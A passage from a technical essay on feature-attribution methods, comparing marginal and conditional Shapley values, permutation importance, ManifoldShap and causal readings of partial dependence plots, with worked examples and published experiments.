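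Model B outputs the second coin, and its conditional scores are also 1/4 and 1/4. The conditional value function uses only the model's outputs on inputs that occur, so two models that agree on those inputs always have the same conditional scores. Model B's marginal scores are 0 and 1/2, which correctly show that it uses the second coin.

The ignored coin's score of 1/4 does not violate the dummy axiom, which the Shapley value satisfies. Janzing and colleagues explain in their 2019 paper that the axiom applies to the value function, not to the model. Knowing the second coin changes the conditional expectation, so the coin is not a dummy in the game, even though the program ignores it.

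Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a model trained on data from 442 patients to predict the progress of diabetes from ten features. The model used only three of the features, but the conditional scores also gave credit to the other seven. They warn that an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it does.

They also found a problem with estimating conditional scores from exact matches in the data. If each of a patient's measurements is unique to her, knowing any one of them identifies her record. Whichever feature comes first then gets all the credit, so averaging over every order gives all the features the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would make all ten features tie. An analyst can avoid this by averaging over patients with similar values, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have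 to be. A better estimate can reduce this problem, but it wouldn't change the scores for the coins, because we already know their distribution exactly.

### Leaving a feature out as an intervention

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal value function was the right choice all along, so nobody should treat it as a rough approximation. Their argument rests on the earlier point that a program's inputs cause its output. To find what the known features T contribute, we therefore intervene on those inputs and let the others keep their ordinary joint distribution. The expected output is then

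E[Y | do(Xₜ = xₜ)] = E[f(xₜ, U)]

which is the marginal value function.

They wrote the paper partly to discourage other researchers from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation. They acknowledge that the 2016 paper on QII already contained all of their ideas, at least implicitly. But the QII paper appeared before SHAP, so it couldn't address the confusion SHAP's definition caused.

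The inputs clearly cause the output, but whether leaving a feature out should count as an intervention depends on what the analyst wants to know. She has to keep the other inputs fixed to learn how the program responds to its inputs, but she can use the conditional value function without making a causal mistake if she wants to know how much a feature reveals about the output. A practical drawback of intervening is that it can create inputs that never occur, such as a child with a driving licence.

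Descriptions of QII differ on how it draws values when several features are missing. Sundararajan and Najmi say it draws each feature's value separately from that feature's own distribution, which would also break the correlations among the missing features. Drawing all the values from a single donor, as in the set influence described earlier, preserves those correlations.

Sundararajan and Najmi's objection applies to both value functions. Suppose a model adds two independent features, x₁ and x₂, which equal 2 with probabilities p and q respectively and otherwise equal 1. For the input (2, 2), their scores are 1 − p and 1 − q. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, x₁ scores 0.1 and x₂ scores 0.9, although both have the same value and the same role in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi call this a violation of symmetry.

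Janzing and colleagues reply that the result is reasonable because the scores explain why this output differs from the average, and a value of 2 is ordinary for the first feature but unusual for the second. A feature at its mean would contribute nothing to the difference. Their reply seems right, and it fits Sundararajan and Najmi's own definition of symmetry, which requires equal scores only when the two features also have equal reference values.

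Sundararajan and Najmi's alternative, Baseline Shapley, takes all missing values from one fixed reference person. They prove that only this method satisfies a particular list of axioms, including that a feature the model ignores gets no credit and that changing a feature's units doesn't change its score. The analyst still has to choose the reference. For a refused loan applicant, they suggest a reference person who shares the features she can't change, such as her age, so that those features get no credit. If no reference stands out, they suggest averaging the scores over randomly chosen ones, which gives the marginal scores again. For model A and the input (1, 1), the reference (0, 0) gives scores of 1 and 0, and the reference (1, 1) gives 0 and 0, so the averages are 1/2 and 0.

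### Benchmarks that assume the answer

Janzing and colleagues also tested the two value functions numerically. They used linear models, f(x) = α₀ + Σ αᵢxᵢ, and took the correct score for feature i to be its coefficient times its deviation from the mean:

αᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

One set of experiments used features drawn from a multivariate Gaussian distribution, first with three features, one of which had a coefficient of zero, and then with ten, three of which did. The other coefficients were random, and each experiment had 1,000 runs. Another experiment used 10,299 samples of smartphone activity data with 561 features. Each of its 1,000 runs involved picking four features at random, training a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explaining a randomly chosen case. The paper presents histograms of the errors as evidence for the marginal value function.

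However, the benchmark is the formula for the marginal score. When feature i becomes known in a linear model, the marginal value function only replaces the mean E[Xᵢ] with the actual value xᵢ. The value therefore changes by αᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]) regardless of the order in which features become known or how strongly they are correlated. A marginal score can differ from the benchmark only because of errors in estimating the mean or in the calculation. An error in the mean has no effect when the coefficient is zero, which explains why Janzing and colleagues got their most precise results for features with zero coefficients. Lundberg and Lee had already given the same formula for linear models with independent features.

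Rozenfeld gives the conditional scores for a linear model with two features that have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ:

φ₁ = β₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)
φ₂ = β₂x₂ + (ρ/2)(β₁x₂ − β₂x₁)

The terms with ρ cancel when we add the two scores, so the total is the same as for the marginal scores. The requirement that scores add up to the difference from the average therefore doesn't favour either value function. If the model ignores the first feature, β₁ is zero, but φ₁ is (ρ/2)β₂x₁.

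*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the example f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, where every feature has mean 0 and variance 1. For the input (1, 1, 1), the marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8 and x₁ is independent of both, the conditional scores are 1, 2.4 and 2.6. Janzing and colleagues count such shifts of credit as errors in their experiments. The results show how much the two definitions can differ, but they don't establish which one is right.

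Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, ran the opposite test. They took the conditional scores as the true ones and measured the error of Kernel SHAP, which computes marginal scores. With three Gaussian features and a linear model, Kernel SHAP did well when the features were independent, but every method they tried for estimating the conditional scores did better once the correlation exceeded 0.05. This result can't show that conditional scores are the right choice either, because the test assumed they were correct. The two kinds of score can also still be close at such a low correlation. For the model x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.05, each marginal score differs from the conditional one by only 0.025 times the difference between x₁ and x₂.

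Aas and colleagues have a separate argument for the conditional value function. They want the value function to represent the model's output when we know only some of the features, and the conditional expectation is the guess that minimizes the average squared error. Someone who sees that the second coin is 1 can be sure that model A outputs 1, but the marginal value function still gives an expected output of 1/2.

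To make that guess, an analyst has to model how the features depend on one another. Aas and colleagues offer several methods. One assumes that the features follow a Gaussian distribution. Another gives each past record the weight

exp(−D² / 2σ²)

where D is the distance between the record and the person on the known features. The analyst fills in the missing features from each record and takes the weighted average of the model's outputs. With a small σ, only people very similar to the applicant count. As σ grows, the weights become equal and the result approaches the marginal value function. In their experiments the weighting worked well when only a few features were known, while the Gaussian methods did better when more were known. The conditional scores in a report therefore depend on this extra model as well as on the model it explains.

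### Influence through proxies

Some researchers want a measure that gives credit to features the model doesn't use. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, use redlining as their starting example. Race has no direct influence on the decisions of a lender that doesn't use it, but they say it has an indirect influence if the lender uses postcodes closely linked to race.

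They measure this by altering the other features until nobody can use them to predict race, then recording how much accuracy the model loses:

indirect influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data

Some methods hide the link between two features while altering the values as little as possible. With income and gender, for example, a man at the 30th percentile of men's incomes and a woman at the 30th percentile of women's incomes would both receive the income halfway between theirs. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group, but the two groups now have the same distribution of incomes. Random replacement would also hide the link with gender, but it would destroy useful information about each person's income.

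The moving company's model uses only strength. To hide gender from it, the auditor changes the lifting records so that they show 40% of the men and 40% of the women can lift, instead of 60% and 20%. This reverses the decision for 20% of the applicants. If the original decisions count as correct and there are equal numbers of men and women, accuracy falls from 100% to 80%. Gender therefore has an indirect influence of 0.2, although its direct influence is zero.

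Adler and colleagues alter one feature at a time and accept that some information may remain in combinations of features. In the tax-office example, neither box alone reveals a person's sex, so the method would alter neither box. It would then give sex an indirect influence of zero, even though the office flags all women and no men.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that the conditional value function follows the same principle, because it gives a feature credit for helping to predict the others. One applicant to the moving company is a woman who can't lift the weight. Her chance of being hired is 40% if we know nothing about her, 20% if we know only that she is a woman, and zero once we know that she can't lift the weight. Her conditional scores are −0.1 for gender and −0.3 for lifting,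 and her marginal scores are 0 for gender and −0.4 for lifting.

The score of −0.1 shows that being a woman is associated with being refused, which would interest a regulator. It doesn't show whether the company needs strong workers or uses the lifting test to keep women out, because the scores would be the same in both cases. An applicant who sees only the scores might also wrongly think that the model used her gender. Merrick and Taly consider it paradoxical to give credit to an unused feature, and Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between the two value functions as a catch-22.

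### How a copied feature changes the scores

Conditional scores also depend on which features appear in the list, as Kumar and colleagues show by adding an exact copy of a feature. In the earlier example of a classifier that approves only old people with a high income, age and income each score 3/8 for an approved applicant before any copy is added.

Now suppose her record lists income twice, once in dollars and once in euros. Her conditional scores become 5/12 for age and 1/6 for each income field. Age gains credit and the income fields together lose it, although no decision has changed. This is because age now follows at least one income field in four of the six orders, instead of one of two, and it contributes more once we know her income. If the model reads only the dollar field, the marginal scores stay at 3/8 each for age and the dollar field, and the euro field gets 0.

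Kumar and colleagues see a problem here for audits. If one field is a sensitive attribute and another matches it perfectly, an auditor who lists both will get different numbers from an auditor who lists only one. But marginal scores have a related weakness, since they depend on which of two identical fields the model reads. Two models that make the same decisions about everyone can therefore get different reports.

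The list of features also explains a result that Sundararajan and Najmi present as a failure of linearity. Their dataset contains one very rare record, (x, y) = (5, 5), and equal numbers of (1, 1) and (1, 2). For the rare record, they give y a score of 22.5 in the model y² and 0 in the model x, but 13.25 in the model x + y². For the separate models, they list only the feature that each model uses. If we list both features every time, y scores 11.25 in the model y² and 2 in the model x, which add up to 13.25 as linearity requires.

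### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues propose that the two value functions are useful for different purposes. Marginal scores are "true to the model" because they credit only features the model uses, while conditional scores are "true to the data" because they reflect the correlations among the features. The four researchers include Lundberg and Lee, who originally defined SHAP with the conditional value function.

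One of their examples uses health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its marginal scores were zero. When they included it among the features given conditional scores, it received credit and the other features received less. They suggest that this could help an auditor detect whether a model indirectly depends on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded. They add that a simple correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for the excluded one.

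In one experiment supporting marginal scores, a logistic regression predicted default on loans from the company LendingClub. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by marginal score and by conditional score, then set up to ten features to the population mean, starting at the top of each ranking. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

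The test favours marginal scores by design. In logistic regression, the log odds are a linear function of the features, so setting a feature to its mean lowers them by exactly its marginal score. Replacing features in order of marginal score therefore lowers the log odds at least as fast as any other order. Chen and colleagues give the same explanation. The result confirms that marginal scores predict what happens when somebody edits the inputs. But a real applicant can't set her age to the average, and if she earns more, other parts of her record may change too.

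*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that explanations true to the model take the model out of the context in which people use it, so they don't help assess its impact on real populations. This objection is reasonable for a regulator studying a whole lending market, but a bank's engineer looking for a faulty input would still need the marginal scores.

Chen and colleagues illustrated the use of conditional scores by looking for genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then trained a Lasso regression, a method that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by their conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. If the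 Lasso picks the wrong gene from a correlated group, the right one gets no credit under the marginal value function but gets a share under the conditional one.

This experiment is a fairer test, because the researchers knew which genes mattered without relying on either formula. They also trained an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients across correlated genes, and explained it with marginal scores. This approach worked about as well as conditional scores for the Lasso. It took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. A scientist who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to change the model than the value function. With either approach, a gene can get credit because it is correlated with a cause, so a high score is only a reason to test the gene further.

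### The dispute since 2024

Rozenfeld rejects the compromise and argues that conditional scores are unsound. For two features, he calculates the scores we would get if X₁ caused X₂ and if X₂ caused X₁. The conditional Shapley value is the average of the two. In the two-coin example, this amounts to assuming that setting either coin would also turn the other. He concludes that the conditional value function treats correlation as causation, and that the marginal one has only practical problems, such as sparse data and models that predict badly on unfamiliar inputs.

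His calculation is correct, but it restates the definition. With two features, the Shapley value averages over the two orders in which they can be added, and each order matches one direction of causation. The calculation is a good reason not to read conditional scores as causal effects, but it doesn't refute Aas and colleagues. They use the conditional expectation to predict the output from partial information, which doesn't require a causal direction between the features.

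Other recent work still treats the question as open. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) both call the choice "a source of controversy" and compare the two kinds of score on prediction tasks from US census data. Both also wrongly list Aas and colleagues, who argued for the conditional value function, as supporters of the marginal one.

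You can't tell from the name SHAP which value function somebody used. Janzing and colleagues noted in 2019 that the SHAP library's TreeExplainer, which explains models built from decision trees, had changed in line with their argument. Kumar and colleagues list two versions of its algorithm, TreeSHAP. The works from 2025 and 2026 ran the library's explainer for linear models in both a marginal and a conditional form. The table follows the classification by Kumar and colleagues.

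| Method | Value function in the definition | Value function computed |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Conditional | Marginal |
| QII | Marginal | Marginal |
| TreeSHAP, interventional version | Marginal | Marginal |
| TreeSHAP, conditional version | Conditional | Conditional |
| Aas and colleagues | Conditional | Conditional |

The conditional version of TreeSHAP estimates its expectations from the share of training records that reach each end point of a tree. The trees contain no information about features they don't use, so those features get no credit, unlike body mass index in the health example. Aas and colleagues found that TreeSHAP's estimates of conditional scores could be highly inaccurate when features depend on one another.

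Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that publish such scores, so that readers can see the assumptions behind them. Stating the value function is especially important in a discrimination case. Apart from estimation error, a nonzero marginal score for gender means that the model responds to the gender field, whereas a nonzero conditional score can occur even if the model never received that field.

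## Measuring influence when altered inputs could not occur

An analyst who randomly redraws the pregnancy field in patient data creates records of pregnant men, which no clinic has. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that she then evaluates the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data contained no such patients, so the model's predictions for them depend on how the learning method extrapolates. QII, permutation importance and Shapley values with the marginal value function all use such predictions.

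Suppose half of a clinic's patients are women and half of the women are pregnant. Model C flags every pregnant patient for extra checks, and model D flags every patient who is both female and pregnant. The two models agree on every real patient, so no amount of training data could favour one over the other. For a pregnant woman, both models output 1, which is 3/4 above the average. With the marginal value function, model C's attribution assigns all 3/4 to pregnancy, while model D's assigns 1/2 to pregnancy and 1/4 to sex. Each attribution describes its model correctly, but the two differ only because model C would flag a pregnant man and model D would not, although no such patients exist.

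Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that the problem is general. When features depend on one another exactly, some equation holds for every real case. For the two coins that always agree, the equation is x₂ − x₁ = 0. Adding a multiple of this zero to a model changes its formula but not its output on any real input. Model A, which outputs the first coin, becomes

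f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c(x₂ − x₁)

With c = 1, this is model B. With c = 10, the marginal scores when both coins are 1 are −4.5 and 5, although the output for a real pair is always 0 or 1.

Scores like these also occur with real data. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) used a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features to predict house values in Boston, measured in thousands of dollars. For one house, worth 8.8 and predicted at 6.0, SHAP gave the property tax rate a score of 448. Scores for highway access went as low as about −400. The model predicted −1,000, or minus one million dollars, for one altered version of the house. For a random forest trained on the same data, importance scores changed much less when the researchers ruled out unrealistic inputs. A forest averages outcomes from its training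 records, so it can't predict a value outside their range.

In general, a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can make its explanation misleading, even if the model is accurate on every real case.

### Why shuffling can inflate correlated features

To measure this effect, Hooker and Mentch generated data from a rule they knew:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

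Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Random forests, neural networks and linear regressions were trained on 2,000 records at a time. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them in the order of their coefficients for all three kinds of model. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked them too high for the forests and networks: above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The ranking for the linear regressions remained correct.

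The error arises when a flexible model has to extrapolate, or predict for inputs far from any in its training data. Hooker and Mentch prove that in a linear regression, a feature's expected importance depends only on its coefficient and how much its values vary, so shuffling correlated features does not cause the error by itself.

A smaller experiment shows how this happens in a forest. The output was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ had no effect but was strongly correlated with x₁, so the two were both low or both high in the training records. Shuffling x₂ creates records with a low x₁ and a high x₂. A tree has no training records there, so it uses an average from either the low end or the high end. Often it uses the high end, which is wrong because x₁ is low, and the change in prediction makes x₂ appear to matter. Neural networks fail differently. When a hundred networks were trained on data of this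 kind, their predictions differed more the further the inputs were from the real ones.

More data removed the error when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the error shrank but persisted with 5,000 records.

Hooker and Mentch also tested a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values and kept the same forest, but low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. This comparison is weaker evidence of extrapolation, because a new forest can rely on other features that carry the same information, such as the season. Retraining avoids unrealistic inputs, but it does not measure how the existing model uses the feature.

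### Using labelled records alone

Sliwinski and colleagues avoid altered inputs by never running the model. Their monotone influence measures use only a table of records and the label, or decision, that each one received. For a person x, the measure gives every feature a number, which is positive if a higher value of the feature goes with x's own label among similar cases. They derive it from six axioms:

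1. **Shift invariance:** adding the same amounts to every record leaves the influences unchanged.
2. **Rotation and reflection faithfulness:** if we treat the influences as an arrow and rotate or reflect the whole dataset, the arrow turns with it.
3. **Continuity:** small changes in the records produce small changes in influence.
4. **Flip invariance:** swapping the two labels throughout the table changes nothing.
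5. **Monotonicity:** adding a record with a higher value of feature i cannot lower i's influence if the record has x's label, and cannot raise it if the record has the other label.
6. **Non-bias:** if coin tosses decide the labels of all the other records, every feature's expected influence is zero.

The case for monotonicity is that if a bank claims it refused someone because of his age, finding older people whom it also refused should strengthen the claim, and finding older people whom it approved should weaken it. Together, the axioms allow only measures of the form

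φ(x) = Σ s(x, y) · α(‖y − x‖) · (y − x)

where the sum runs over all other records y. The sign s is +1 if y has the same label as x and −1 if it doesn't. The distance between the records is ‖y − x‖, and α is a weight that depends only on this distance and is never negative.

Suppose x = (0, 0) and there are two other records, (1, 0) with the same label as x and (0, 1) with the opposite label. With all weights equal to 1, the first record adds (1, 0) and the second subtracts (0, 1), so the influences are (1, −1). The first influence is positive because raising that feature moves x towards the record with the same label, and the second is negative because raising that feature moves x towards the record with the opposite label.

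The proof starts with a table of two records. Monotonicity and rotation faithfulness force the arrow to lie along the line between them, pointing towards a record with the same label or away from one with the opposite label. Flip invariance and non-bias make the arrow equally long in both cases. Each further record adds another arrow of the same kind.

The axioms don't determine α. If the opposite-label record is at (0, 2) instead, a constant weight gives (1, −2), a weight of one over the distance gives (1, −1), and a weight of one over the distance squared gives (1, −1/2). The last choice emphasizes nearby records most, and Sliwinski and colleagues used it for their photographs of happy and sad faces. The 2015 count found no influence in these pictures. For one happy face, the new measure highlighted a bright mouth with dark corners, and changing the pixels in the arrow's direction seemed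 to widen the smile. For a tilted face it produced nothing meaningful, probably because the dataset had few similar pictures.

Rotating the data makes sense for pixels, which all share one brightness scale, but less so for income and age. Recording income in cents instead of dollars changes the distances between applicants, which changes the measured influence of age.

A measure that never changes an input can still have a causal meaning if its comparisons isolate the effect of one feature, as an experiment would. The 2015 count compared people who were alike in every other feature, so only that one recorded feature could explain a difference in their decisions. The monotone measure compares people who differ in many features and credits them all at once, so it measures association. In the two-coin example, the real records are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and both coins get the same influence whether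 the labels come from model A or model B.

Sliwinski and colleagues found the same problem in data from the Chicago police, who used an algorithm to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The algorithm didn't use race or the date of a person's last contact with the police. For one 18-year-old with a score of 346, race had an influence of 38.55 and the date of last contact had an influence of 45.32. Of the 14 features, only age had a larger influence in absolute value, at −66.35. The researchers acknowledge that finding out whether race is an input requires black-box access.

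The measure can recover a causal result. Suppose the table contains every combination of some yes-or-no features, and we replace the sign s with the difference between the two records' outputs, as the researchers did for the Chicago scores. If each weight is one over the number of features that differ, a feature's influence, summed over all the records that lack it, is a fixed multiple of its Banzhaf index. The coin that model A does not use then gets a total of zero. But completing the table for the two coins means adding pairs that never occur, and the measure was meant to avoid such pairs.

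### Averaging the slope at real inputs

Another approach is to change an input very slightly. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, use the partial derivative, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed. Their measure, distributional influence, averages it over a distribution P of inputs that the analyst chooses:

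χᵢ(f, P) = E[∂f/∂xᵢ], with the inputs drawn from P

P can cover a single case, all pictures of cats or the whole dataset. Three axioms lead to this formula. Under linear agreement, a feature's influence in a linear model is its coefficient. Under distributional marginality, feature i has the same influence on two models if their partial derivatives for i are equal at every input that P can produce. Under distribution linearity, if P is a mixture of several distributions, the influence is the average of the influences under each, weighted by each one's share of the mixture.

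The proof starts with any single input, where we can replace the model with a linear one that has the same slope for feature i. Distributional marginality implies that feature i has the same influence on both models, and linear agreement implies that this influence equals the slope. Distribution linearity then extends the result from single inputs to any distribution by averaging.

The influences need not add up to the output. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (2, 3), they are 3 and 2, while the output is 6. Leino and colleagues see no reason to require a fixed total, because they want to measure how sensitive the output is to each input, not divide the output among the inputs. Derivatives can be used in the same way for internal parts of a network, so an analyst can also measure the influence of a single neuron.

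They tested this on VGG16, a network that recognizes objects in photographs. For a given class, such as chainsaws, they took one layer, kept the neurons with the strongest positive and negative influence, and switched off the rest. The full network recognized 14% of the chainsaws, and the reduced one recognized 71%. When they chose neurons by activity instead, the reduced network recognized 21%. Choosing by influence also improved recognition more than choosing by activity in the other four classes they reported. They tried many numbers of neurons and kept the best result for each method, so the gains over the full network may be somewhat overstated, but the comparison between the two methods is fairer.

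Distributional influence is still causal because each slope measures the effect of a small intervention on one input. It also avoids large jumps into regions without data. But a small change cannot detect a distant threshold, as Hooker and Mentch point out for methods based on derivatives. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least $40,000, and no applicant earns close to that amount. The slope is zero for every applicant, so income has no measured influence even though it decides every case. A field such as "has a job" has no values between 0 and 1, so a small change to it produces an input that could not occur.

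Opposite slopes can also cancel when averaged. The tax office that flags returns with exactly one of two boxes ticked could write its rule as x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. The slope for the first box is 1 if the second box is empty and −1 if the second box is ticked. If half of all returns have the second box ticked, the first box's average influence is zero.

Leino and colleagues say that their second axiom makes the measure depend only on how the model behaves where the data lie. This is true if real inputs surround each point, but not if features are exactly tied. Moving one coin even slightly breaks its tie to the other. The model x₁ + 10(x₂ − x₁) therefore has influences of −9 and 10, while model A, which gives the same output on every real pair, has influences of 1 and 0.

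### Shapley values on realistic inputs

Frye and colleagues return to the conditional value function, which uses the model's outputs only on inputs that fit the data, a set they call the data manifold. To make the calculation practical for data with many features, they either train a generative model to fill in missing features with plausible values or train a second model to predict the original model's output from an incomplete input.

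One test used 10,000 records with 20 features each. In a normal record, the features were either all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the 1% of records that were outliers, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. The researchers trained a model that detected every outlier, and counted an explanation as correct if those five features got the five highest scores. With the marginal value function, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the features had little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. The conditional value function made far fewer errors. The marginal calculation mixes features from records near 0 with features from records near 1, so it turns normal records into outliers.

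The researchers knew which features made each record unusual, but the program may have relied on other features to detect it. In another experiment, Frye and colleagues used a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible sets of those ten features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional scores. Conditional scores thus reflect the information a feature carries, so they can also credit features the program ignores.

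Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, tried to combine realistic inputs with the causal reading. Their value function, ManifoldShap, is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(Xₛ = xₛ), X ∈ Z]

where Z is a region of realistic inputs. The analyst sets the known features and draws the others as in the marginal calculation, but throws away every altered input that falls outside Z before averaging. For the pregnant woman, this means discarding the pregnant men.

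| Scores for a pregnant woman | Model C: sex, pregnancy | Model D: sex, pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 3/4 | 1/4, 1/2 |
| Conditional | 1/8, 5/8 | 1/8, 5/8 |
| ManifoldShap | 0, 3/4 | 0, 3/4 |

Here ManifoldShap gives both models the same scores without crediting sex, but it can't always do so. For a man, it gives sex and pregnancy −1/8 each, even under model C, which does not use sex, because the only realistic input for a man is one without a pregnancy. For two coins that are both 1, it also discards every pair with different values, and each coin scores 1/4, as with the conditional value function.

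According to Taufiq and colleagues, a larger region Z brings the scores closer to those of an unrestricted intervention but admits less realistic inputs. If two models differ by at most δ inside Z, the value of any set of features also differs by at most δ, however much the models differ outside Z.

A test of ManifoldShap used two features, x₁ and x₂, with a correlation of 0.85. One model outputs x₁, and a second agrees with it on about 99.9% of the data but also depends on x₂ elsewhere. For the first model, which ignores x₂, x₂ should never get the larger score. An unrestricted intervention never gave it the larger score, but ManifoldShap did in 4% of 500 cases and the conditional value function did in more than 30%. For the second model, x₂ got the larger score in more than half of the cases with an unrestricted intervention, but in only about 10% with ManifoldShap.

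An analyst has to estimate Z, often by training another model to recognize realistic inputs. Taufiq and colleagues ran tests on two real datasets, using models whose behaviour changed at the edge of the same region Z that they used for the scores. An outside auditor would face a harder task. The definition also requires the person's own record to be inside Z, so an applicant with a very unusual record might get no explanation.

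Borgonovo and colleagues tested a similar restriction for permutation importance instead of Shapley values. They convert each feature's ranks to a normal distribution, predict the feature from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors and convert the results back. They prove that the altered records follow the original distribution if the dependence between features is a Gaussian copula. In the Boston regression, their method reduced the importance of one zoning feature from about 220 to 0.72.

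They also repeated Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature experiment. With ordinary shuffling, only the forest inflated the importance of the correlated features, while the neural network's scores stayed close to those for independent features. How much extrapolation distorts a network's scores may therefore depend on how the network was built and trained. With restricted shuffling, the linear model and the network nearly matched the values that Borgonovo and colleagues took as correct, and the forest's scores varied more.

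Those values are correct under the restricted definition. The importance of x₁ falls from 0.167 when it is independent of x₂ to 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9, although its coefficient is 1 in both cases. At the higher correlation, ordinary shuffling still gives x₁ a score near 0.167 for a linear regression that has learned this linear rule. The regression extrapolates correctly, so extrapolation error can't explain the difference. The shuffling score reflects how strongly the model responds to x₁, while the restricted score reflects how much the model relies on information in x₁ that the other features don't provide.

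## Accounting for features that cause other features

Raising the income field in a lending model shows how the program responds to a higher income. Under some conditions, it also shows how a real rise in income would affect the applicant's chance of repaying. Otherwise, an analyst has to add information about which features cause which others to estimate that effect.

### When a plot of the model shows a real effect

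A partial dependence plot, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, shows how a model's average output varies with one feature. To plot income, for example, the analyst enters the same income for everybody in the data, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other incomes. Each point on the curve is the marginal value function for a set containing only income.

Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that this is the adjustment formula from causal inference, with the model in place of nature. Let R be the real outcome, such as repayment, as distinct from the model's output. The two formulas are

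partial dependence: Σ f(x₁, u) · P(u)
real effect: E[R | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ E[R | x₁, u] · P(u)

where both sums run over all combinations u of values for the other features. They give the same number if f(x₁, u) equals E[R | x₁, u], which means that the model has learned the true average outcome for every kind of case. The second formula also has to be valid, and for that the other features must meet Pearl's back-door criterion:

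1. None of them is an effect of feature 1.
2. Together they block every back-door path, meaning every route between feature 1 and the outcome that starts with an arrow into feature 1. For example, education might raise both income and the chance of repaying, and including education among the features blocks that route.

Zhao and Hastie tried this on data from 506 areas of Boston to estimate the effect of air pollution on house prices. They assumed that pollution doesn't cause any of the other recorded features, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that these features block all the back-door paths. Three kinds of model gave curves in which predicted prices hardly changed until pollution reached a concentration of about 0.67, where prices dropped. If the assumptions hold, this drop is an effect of pollution, but Zhao and Hastie leave that open because an unmeasured common cause could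 also produce it.

In the same data, distance from the city's employment centres violates the first condition. Prices rise with distance, but a random forest's predictions fall when distance increases and the other features stay fixed, especially very close to the centres. Distance affects some of those other features, perhaps including crime, so holding them fixed removes part of its effect. Zhao and Hastie argue that location is unlikely to be an effect of anything else in the data, so the rise in prices with distance estimates its total effect. The forest shows only the direct effect, which is that people pay more to live near the centres if everything else about the area is the same. Someone who read the partial dependence plot as the total effect would get its direction wrong.

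Even a correct total effect may not help with a decision. Zhao and Hastie describe a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Their risk was lower because the hospital had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If the hospital had relied on the model to send asthma patients home, they would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

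### Looking for direct causes

Cheng and colleagues ask only whether a feature is a direct cause of the real outcome. They switch a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1 in every record, keep the other features fixed and average the change in the prediction. They prove that this average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause, under the conditions described earlier, including a perfectly accurate model and no unobserved causes.

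Half of the theorem needs a further condition, because effects in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose that, at the tax office that flags returns with exactly one of two boxes ticked, half of all returns have the second box ticked, and the first box is ticked on 50% of those returns and 20% of the others. Ticking the first box causes a flag on half of the returns and prevents one on the other half, so its average effect is zero although it is a direct cause. These data satisfy all the stated conditions. A nonzero average effect is therefore better evidence that a feature is a direct cause than a zero average effect is that it isn't.

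When some causes are unrecorded, a nonzero average can also mean that a feature is standing in for one of them. Cheng and colleagues allow this if the feature is a cause or an effect of the unrecorded cause. They count it as a success because the feature points to a real cause, although it isn't one itself. In the drowning model, for example, ice cream sales could stand in for temperature.

They tested the theorems on data from random causal graphs with 40 to 80 variables. The share of direct causes with a nonzero average was mostly between 93% and 99% when the model had all the variables. It fell to about 70% when six causes were hidden and no recorded feature could stand in for them. The scoring formula printed in the paper can't give a result below 100%, so they presumably meant the share of true causes found. That share doesn't count features wrongly identified as causes, so the experiments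 provide little evidence of how often a nonzero average is misleading.

### Drawing the effects along with their causes

Heskes and colleagues put the causal relations among the features into the value function itself. In their causal Shapley values, the known features S take the person's values by intervention in the world, and the features they cause change accordingly:

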